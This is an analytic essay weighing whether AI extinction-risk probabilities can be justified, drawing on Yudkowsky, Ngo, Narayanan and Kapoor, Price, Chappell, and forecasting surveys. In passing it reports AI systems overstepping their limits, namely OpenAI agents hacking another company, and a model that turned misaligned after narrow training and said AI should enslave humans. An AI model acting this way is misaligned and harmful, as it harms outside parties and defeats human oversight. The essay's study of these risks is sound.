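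Engineers can tell whether the Carnot limit applies to a machine because they know what makes something a heat engine. Nobody has given an equally clear test for whether an AI system is the kind of agent that the extinction argument describes.

The defenders also asked for a specific difference, and one commenter who shared many of Yudkowsky's intuitions suggested one. Some people care mostly about whom they respect and help, and much less about what the world as a whole should look like. If training could give an AI motives like these, it might be very capable without far-reaching plans. The example doesn't show that training will do this, but it does mean the theory's supporters need a reason to expect motives about the world as a whole to prevail instead.

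### Wentworth's test on bacteria

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave Ngo the most direct answer, a testable prediction. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources. It can often convert one substance into another and back, which helps when its surroundings change. Wentworth predicted that at any time, one could assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs.

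Suppose that substance A is worth 3, substance B is worth 5, and a unit of energy is worth 1. Converting A into B with one unit of energy turns inputs worth 4 into something worth 5, so the cell can allow it. Converting B back into A loses 2, so the cell should suppress it. If the cell ran both reactions together, it would burn energy and end up where it began, like the agent that pays a penny to go round the pizza circle. No set of values could allow both reactions, because B would have to be worth more than A, and A at least as much as B. The prediction is rather obvious with only two substances, but in a network of hundreds of reactions, a wasteful loop could be long and hard to spot, and the prediction could easily fail.

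Wentworth hadn't seen any experiments on this, so it was a real advance prediction. He expected some exceptions, since a cell might burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly. But he said biologists who investigated an exception should find that the cell was getting some benefit they had overlooked. If they found none, he would count that as very strong evidence against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful and thought collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to help other people understand what Yudkowsky meant.

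I think this answers the charge that the theory is too vague to test, but it does much less to support near-certainty. If the prediction came true, it would show that natural selection had removed a lot of waste from bacteria, which don't plan. Wentworth distinguished coherence, which here means not wasting resources, from consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their results. He thought that either could occur without the other, and that an agent with plenty of resources might reach its goals quite wastefully. Efficient metabolism in bacteria is not evidence that AI systems will plan toward outcomes incompatible with human life, which the extinction argument requires.

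Another commenter cited reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, as a success for the theory. Many of its algorithms use the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best situation that can follow. DeepMind used this approach to train a program that played Atari games. So engineers can build useful systems with the idea of utility. But Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that claiming credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility would be too easy. The example is also weak evidence about what happens inside a network trained in some other way.

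### From a good argument to 95 percent

Suppose someone thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 99% if the theory is right and 50% if it is wrong. To reach 95% overall, she has to be about 92% sure that the theory is right. If the 50% were 20%, she would have to be about 95% sure.

Yudkowsky could reply that he has other reasons for pessimism. When Rohin Shah drafted a summary of the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked him not to call this one his "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah asked whether it was one of several independent arguments. If the other arguments support 90% by themselves, someone needs to be only about 56% sure of this one to reach 95%. But the other arguments then need testing too, and they have to be independent, because arguments that all depend on the same picture of goal-directed AI would fail together.

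Shah agreed that goal-directed planning is a major danger and that people will eventually build systems that do it. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky for reasons that don't require the theory to be wrong. Partial safeguards, such as having an AI propose plans that humans carry out, might prevent disaster until AI systems were capable enough to help end the danger. An AI's goals might turn out good enough without much effort, and people might agree not to take the worst risks. He claimed only that the first two possibilities were "non-trivially probable", but near-certainty of disaster requires all three to be very unlikely.

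Paul Christiano made a similar objection in 2022, in a long list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He said that many of Yudkowsky's considerations were good, but that his confident assertions went much further than his arguments supported. Christiano argued that even if people have to align the first truly dangerous AI correctly on the first try, they can still learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. He expects AI to improve fairly gradually, which would give people more time to learn. He still took the risk seriously, and put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

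In an essay about reasons for hope, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, called high confidence in near-certain doom unjustified, though he was quite pessimistic himself. In a comment under the essay, he said he found a P(doom) of 10% less credible than one of 90%, and he guessed that the figure would be about 80% if nobody attempted alignment. He also called a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible. He seems to think that a reasonable person might reach 95%, but that nobody should be sure it is the right figure. Someone who finds 50% and 95% equally credible should give an estimate between them, so this kind of doubt lowers the highest estimates without making the situation look good.

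The forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts arguments that rely on concepts developed before deep learning. Old concepts can remain useful, as calculus has for engineers. But Yudkowsky's experience with recursive self-improvement shows why the worry is reasonable, because a valid argument can still direct attention to the wrong development. Reviewers of his 2025 book with Soares had related complaints. Collier wrote in *More Was Possible* that the book was full of premises that weren't fully explained. Kraus (2025) stated his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

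### Ngo's present view

Ngo still takes the danger seriously. In *Dreamers and Doomers*, a 2026 episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he said people should be extremely careful when building something smarter than themselves, and that he doesn't think anyone can rebut this. He has much more sympathy for Yudkowsky than for people who dismiss the risk. He finds the core argument compelling enough to justify spending his career on the problem, but "not detailed enough for us to put too much weight on it".

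He also doubts that anyone can give doom a meaningful probability yet. He compared the attempt to forecasting the date of the Industrial Revolution in the year 1500, without knowing what it would be. In his interview with Hsu, he said that understanding doom well enough to give a probability would be about half the work of preventing it. If researchers could prove things about which dangerous goals an AI would have, they would know much more about how to give it different ones.

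This is a plausible account of how the research might go, but proving that something is impossible doesn't always reveal an alternative that works. Physicists can prove that perpetual motion machines are impossible without finding a new source of energy. Someone could conceivably prove that a whole class of training methods fails to control an AI's goals without finding a method that succeeds. So near-certainty doesn't strictly require most of a solution, but it does require an argument closer to a proof than the present one.

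Someone can demand a deep theory and still not expect disaster without one. In an online discussion of safety research, Shah described Ngo's view as being that people must understand intelligence from first principles or everyone dies. Ngo said he didn't endorse this. He thinks researchers have to attempt something principled if they want to be reliably helpful, and he puts P(doom) below 50%.

Shah found this combination strange. He argued that if disaster is neither almost certain nor almost impossible, there should be many ordinary improvements that make it less likely. Ngo accepted that practical engineering might reduce the risk, but he thought this would require some luck and that such work could also do harm. His position is consistent, because a person can believe both that nobody will *know* an AI is safe without a better theory and that it will probably turn out to be safe.

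### How the forecasts have done

Yudkowsky has a poor record of predicting when things will happen. He once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). In the 2021 dialogue he told Ngo that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars, though he later called that wording incautious. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. These failures are a reason to distrust his timing, but they are weaker evidence against his theory of goals, which doesn't predict when anything will happen.

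Recent experiments on how AI systems respond to training are more relevant. In 2025 Owain Evans and his colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results as very surprising.

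Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't have predicted the result either, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He took it as a sign that training was linking many good qualities, so that a model which lost one tended to lose the others. The experiment supports his claim that training can produce motives nobody intended. It also gives some support to his critics, because if bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task to everything else, good behaviour might spread in the same way.

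Ngo hasn't shown that he can do better. He now studies intelligent agents as groups of smaller agents that can conflict with one another, and he told Hsu that this may help explain why training a model toward some values can make the opposite values easier to bring out. He described this as a loose analogy, and other people had already noticed the effect. By his own standard, his theory deserves little credit for this explanation until he uses it to predict something new. He and Yudkowsky could both test their theories by writing down how far they expect a trait to spread under a particular kind of training before anyone runs the experiment.

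## The case that no current estimate is fit to guide policy

Ngo's objection applies to estimates near 100%, and he is still willing to put P(doom) below 50%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments shouldn't rely on the lower figures either. They say nobody has justified any particular number well enough for a government to defend a costly policy with it. They don't deny that unique events have probabilities, and they don't object to academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately.

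### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic. She can count past cases, derive her estimate from a theory, or ask people to trust her judgement.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Someone always has to choose the class, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that in 2015 a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

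People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether someone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is most of what we want to know. One reader of their essay suggested encounters between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. Disaster looks likely if we use that class and unlikely if we use the industrial revolution, so the choice of class largely determines the estimate.

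A theory can make up for missing cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel. Forecasters have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain, and then estimating how much a brain does. Even if the assumption and the estimate were both right, they would not show whether people would stay in control.

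Yudkowsky and Soares do have a theory about control, though Ngo's doubts about it apply here too. But Narayanan and Kapoor's demand also applies to optimists, because a very low estimate needs support.

That leaves judgement, which people can exercise well without being able to explain how. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it still has to draw on past cases or a theory, and that without either it is a guess. Geoffrey Hinton seems to accept part of this. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably ask why 10% is more reasonable than 1% or 0.01%.

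They add that a careful forecaster must allow for the chance that the model is wrong, which the model itself can't calculate. The last step of every forecast is therefore a guess, so the need to guess can't be a decisive objection to forecasts about AI. The strength of the objection depends on how much of the final number comes from the guess, and for AI nearly all of it does.

### The contrast with asteroids

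Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among existential risks, which is asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. They can extend that trend to impacts larger than any observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, combined with some physics, give the energy at which an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Together these steps give a probability of catastrophe without any record of past catastrophes.

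A long record isn't enough without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks in which attacks became rarer in a very regular way as the death toll rose. He extends the trend to an attack that kills everyone and gets a chance of about 3 in a billion over fifty years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude of deaths, and he has to extrapolate across another seven. A slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller, and the slope changed considerably even within the period of the study.

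Asteroid forecasts are also incomplete. As titotal notes, astronomers can estimate the chance that a huge asteroid will head for Earth, but nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect it. A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that asteroid forecasts can at least leave out human action and still give a well-defined probability of what happens if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger, and the companies building AI also try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions.

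The evidence has improved somewhat since 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts how about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Researchers can count incidents like this and estimate how often they will happen. But to estimate the risk of extinction, they would have to extrapolate from failures that people could stop to one that nobody can, with far less data than the terrorism study had.

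### Why a track record doesn't settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain her estimate doesn't earn trust in it by being right about other things. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, they say, nobody should believe her, because skill at predicting one doesn't imply skill at predicting the other. They also argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasts can't detect people who exaggerate rare dangers.

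The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If she gives rain an 80% chance, she scores −0.22 when it rains and −1.61 when it doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she never reports less than 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of having the better average score.

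G's habit affects only the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. When she gives 1% to one of these events and it doesn't happen, she scores −0.01, while F scores almost 0. A gap of at most 0.01 on 1% of forecasts puts her average score at most 0.0001 below F's.

Luck makes a much bigger difference. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so luck shifts the average of *N* scores by roughly √(0.1/*N*). After ten million forecasts, that is 0.0001, as large as the gap. After a hundred million, it is about 0.00003, and F's advantage becomes clear. In general, if G never gives a probability below ε, it takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts to show that F is better. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, it takes around 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion in this example.

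These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one of them can get luckier questions than the other. If they answer the same questions, they tie on 99 out of 100 and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough. Roughly 1,000 of those would be about events with a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts imply that ten of these events will happen, but on average only five will. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

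It doesn't help much with AI, however. Suppose there were 300 independent dangers comparable to AI extinction, and a forecaster gave each a 1% chance. If none happened, she would look badly calibrated, because correct forecasts would lead to that result only about 5% of the time. But nobody has 300 such dangers to check, and a good record on rare floods or bankruptcies might not carry over. The scoring argument therefore depends on the missing reference class and isn't a separate objection.

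In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the related complaint that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Very high estimates with a date attached meet this standard. If humanity survives to that date, that is 6.6 bits of evidence against a forecaster who gave extinction a 99% chance, compared with one who was sure of survival. It is only 0.15 bits against a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance. Most people give modest estimates, which are the hardest to test.

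Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so one who is unsure does better to lean toward the top of her range. Strictly, she does best to report the average. If she gives equal weight to 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the average is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. It isn't clear that this is a bias, since a person buying insurance should use the average too. But a published 3% may come almost entirely from one speculative possibility.

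### What tournaments and surveys have found

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind. AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records, often trained to avoid common biases) spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds, with money for those who succeeded. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

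The median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from almost zero to 1%. Few participants changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models behind the estimates of what would happen once powerful AI existed. Participants mostly speculated, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

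The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. The lightning example pulls people toward tiny numbers, but asking for a percentage may pull them toward numbers above 1%, so neither version is obviously neutral.

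The newest large survey of AI researchers, the fourth by AI Impacts, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave AI a median 10% chance of causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

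*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median later doubled to 10%, but that probably exaggerates the change. The mean rose by only about two points, and because respondents favor round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people near the middle change their answers.

About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and those who worry about extinction may have been more willing to do so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that respondents received one of three wordings at random,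 and that the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the three wordings are similar in both what they ask and how they ask it.

In the 2024 survey, researchers thought machines would have an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, they put the even chance at 2098. The definitions differ slightly, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 56 years. If researchers' views on automation depend this much on how the question is phrased, their views on extinction may too.

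| Who answered | When | What the question counted | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential security | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
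| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, beforehand | By early 2026 | Much the same as for AI researchers | 40–60% |

The differences are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that these numbers mostly measure how much each group worries about AI. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who fear it are more likely to attend an event about the danger. This selection doesn't show which group is right, since the people who worry most may have the best reasons.

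Two smaller surveys show the same spread. In an October 2026 survey by Cybernews, more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to give a number. The third group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, and a median of the estimates leaves out their view.

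RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different survey, in which researchers described their concerns in their own words. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was also 10%. The models were presumably trained on text that often mentions this figure, so their agreement is little extra evidence for it.

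### What a government owes the people it restricts

The AI Impacts survey estimate has already reached the policy debate. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of MIRI, who cited the survey and gave the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also counted outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and it didn't include the condition that we keep building AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore survey averages of this kind.

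Their reason is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, unlike a tipster at the Kentucky Derby, whose tip people can ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, which would take something valuable from the people and companies that use such models. Officials who base that rule on a forecast have to explain the reasons for the forecast to those people, and they can't do that if the forecaster has no reasons to give.

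Narayanan and Kapoor also think numbers are a poor way to communicate the risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than the figure they would associate with that label. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague impressions.

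This is a good argument against a law justified only by a percentage, but supporters of a restriction can offer other reasons. A legislator might say that developers can't reliably control their systems' goals, and that some systems have already attacked real companies during tests. Citizens can examine and dispute those claims without a probability estimate. The principle also seems too strict as stated, because reasonable people often reject the beliefs behind a war or a pandemic closure, yet few conclude that governments may never act on contested judgements.

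Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Placing the burden only on that side assumes that letting companies continue leaves everyone alone, but people whom a company exposes to danger can ask for reasons too. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and his post drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that lawmakers, investors and ordinary people began to ask why anyone was racing to build something its own makers thought could destroy humanity.

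### Policies for a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also want policymaking to respond better to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

They also see a use for forecasts of nearer events, on which forecasters can build a track record. But it is hard to define an event that is both measurable and important. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it had little bearing on policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They would rather see forecasts of changes in the labour market or of military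 spending on AI.

Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues against treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that existential threats are valid to worry about and that he is glad people study them. But he thinks more capable AI will take decades to have large effects on the world because there are so many bottlenecks in between.

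This view is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* still lists among their foundational pieces. In that essay they said that past transformations such as the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, yet they now draw deep lessons from the same kind of history. They did allow then that history can offer qualitative insights, and a claim about how slowly factories and offices adopt new tools seems to be one. But an AI that escaped its developers' control wouldn't have to wait for offices to adopt it, so the history of electricity is least informative about the scenario that worries Yudkowsky.

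### Replies from forecasters and sceptics

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, defended using probabilities for unique events. She pointed out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words such as "negligible".

She also argued that numbers make it easier to see what would change someone's mind. She imagined one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both consider how they would react if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it did. The second thinks it has an 80% chance, so it would raise her estimate only to 10.2%.

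The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If the attack has a 1% chance, and the risk after it would be one in a thousand, then this route alone gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. To match that total, her estimate of the risk after the attack could be at most one in 10,000. This supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if she had only said "negligible".

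Hickman's main real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a 34% chance. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from many earlier wars and crises. The example shows that forecasters can forecast an event that has never happened in exactly that form, but forecasting extinction from AI would require much more than that.

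Hickman is more persuasive when she says the distribution of P(doom) figures matters less than what forecasters learn about the warning signs of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that. She also notes that they have their own model, since they say restricting AI would increase the risk, and she asks how large the increase would be.

Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, he wrote, then nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI, though others hold that ignorance itself favours caution. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that a good policy should help even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether it shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

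Their essay has no good answer to this. They claim that restrictions would increase existential risk, which requires comparing the risk under two policies, but they have argued that nobody can estimate it well enough under either. They could drop the claim and say only that restrictions have definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits. That may well be true, but whether to accept the restrictions then depends on how large the risk would have to be to justify them, and on whether anyone can show that it is at least that large.

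## The case that a modest probability is enough to act on

Other writers think many decisions don't need the well-supported number that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. These writers argue that a risk of a few percent is enough to justify serious precautions, and that people can establish that the risk is at least that high without a mature theory of AI.

### Price's principle

This position relies on an ordinary rule of risk management. As the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

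His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

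People often ignore 1% risks, but 1% is high for a crewed launch. Price thinks the standard for AI should be much stricter, because AI could kill eight billion people. As a crude guide he suggests commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as an upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species.

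That limit seems impractical, because nobody can show that the risk from advanced AI is below 1 in 10 million, and the rule would therefore forbid the technology whatever its benefits. The principle is more convincing as a reason to investigate a danger, which is mostly how Price uses it. He criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, arguing that its editors couldn't have had the expertise to be so sure. A long halt to AI development would also require a far greater sacrifice than caution in the shuttle example, where NASA could have waited for a warmer day.

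Price also argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake is worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. He treats AI like the emergency room, so anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to make a very strong case. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments restricting people without good reason, so their standard is closer to a court's. The emergency room standard seems reasonable for safety research, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and the court standard seems reasonable for a ban on open models, which could do much more harm.

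In reply to the objection that the shuttle engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't, Price argues that the difference is one of degree. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and people who manage risks often have to use rough figures based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the degree matters here, because Thiokol's engineers had helped design the system and had data on its seals, as Price acknowledges, while nobody knows the design of a future superintelligence.

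### Chappell's minimal argument

Chappell tries to show, with as few assumptions as possible, that AI passes this low bar. He argues that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, and that we shouldn't expect politics to prevent it by default. Reasonable uncertainty, in his view, therefore leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long after that, and that people might gradually lose their power to AI even if it improves slowly. He concludes only that this warrants urgent research and precautions, and in a footnote he leaves open which ones.

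The 1% in this argument is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance of a catastrophe is lower. If a catastrophe would follow in one case out of ten, the risk over those five years is 0.1%. To reach 5%, someone would need much larger numbers, such as a 25% chance of superintelligence and a 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe. An argument for a risk of a few percent therefore has to support three claims:

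- AI far more capable than people is plausible within the period in question.
- Losing control of it is a live possibility.
- No strong reason pushes the overall risk close to zero.

To support the claim about capability, *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all said they aim to build human-level or superhuman AI. Their companies have spent billions of dollars on it, but the companies could still fail. A commenter called fergusq told Chappell that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, and that language models are not a step towards it. He thought they lacked abilities such as noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning to do it. He also quoted Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's planned computer. Engineers took another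 century to build a general-purpose electronic one.

Chappell replied that fergusq was treating the present as an average decade. He thinks it would surely be on future historians' list of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of progress in computer science before superintelligence. He also said that Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have left a 1% chance that it wouldn't.

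This is a good reply, because 1% is a weak claim. Suppose fergusq is 95% sure that present methods are a dead end, and would give superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if they are not. That already puts his estimate at 1%. David Mathers, who took Chappell's side in much of the discussion, suggested starting from a 25% chance over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade.

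The evidence about control is more direct. Researchers have seen unintended motives in trained models, and OpenAI's agents carried out an attack in 2026. This evidence makes a loss of control a real possibility, though it doesn't show how probable that is with much more capable systems.

### Whether ignorance gives 5% or 0.01%

The remaining claim is that we have no reason to think the risk is close to zero. The economist Tyler Cowen seems to think our ignorance of the future is such a reason. He argues that nobody foresaw the changes the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when their eras began. He considers extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people try to imagine, and concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

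In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what its crew wanted, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Past cases don't give a reliable estimate of the risk, because the answer again depends on the reference class. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100%. Counting possible outcomes doesn't give a reliable estimate either. Killing everyone may be only one of a hundred things the aliens might do,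 but that doesn't make its probability 1%.

Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander quotes but doesn't really answer. Destruction is easier to describe than how millions of people would adapt to a new technology, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to discount some high estimates, but it doesn't show by how much, and it can't justify an estimate of 0.01% without further evidence.

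Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. (His own estimate of extinction from AI, after a lot of thought, was 33%.) The trouble with this rule is that the answer depends on how people divide up the question. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
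- People ban research that would make AI that powerful.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that have dangerous goals.

In their framework, humanity is lost only if all four fail. Suppose someone knows nothing about any of them and gives each a 50% chance of working even if the others have failed. Her P(doom) is then 1 in 16, or about 6%. But if she had divided the same story into thirteen conditions, all necessary for a catastrophe, and given each 50%, she would have reached about 0.01%. Ignorance alone gives her no reason to prefer either division, so it supports neither figure.

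The framework is more useful for seeing what a low estimate requires:

| Chance that each of the four protections works, even if the others have failed | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

An estimate of 0.01% requires being 90% sure of every protection, including that people would catch dangerous systems if science hadn't stalled, no ban had worked and alignment had failed. Hawthorne and his co-authors conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. Low estimates from experts seem to require similar confidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% by setting one of four component probabilities at 50% and the other three at 1% each.

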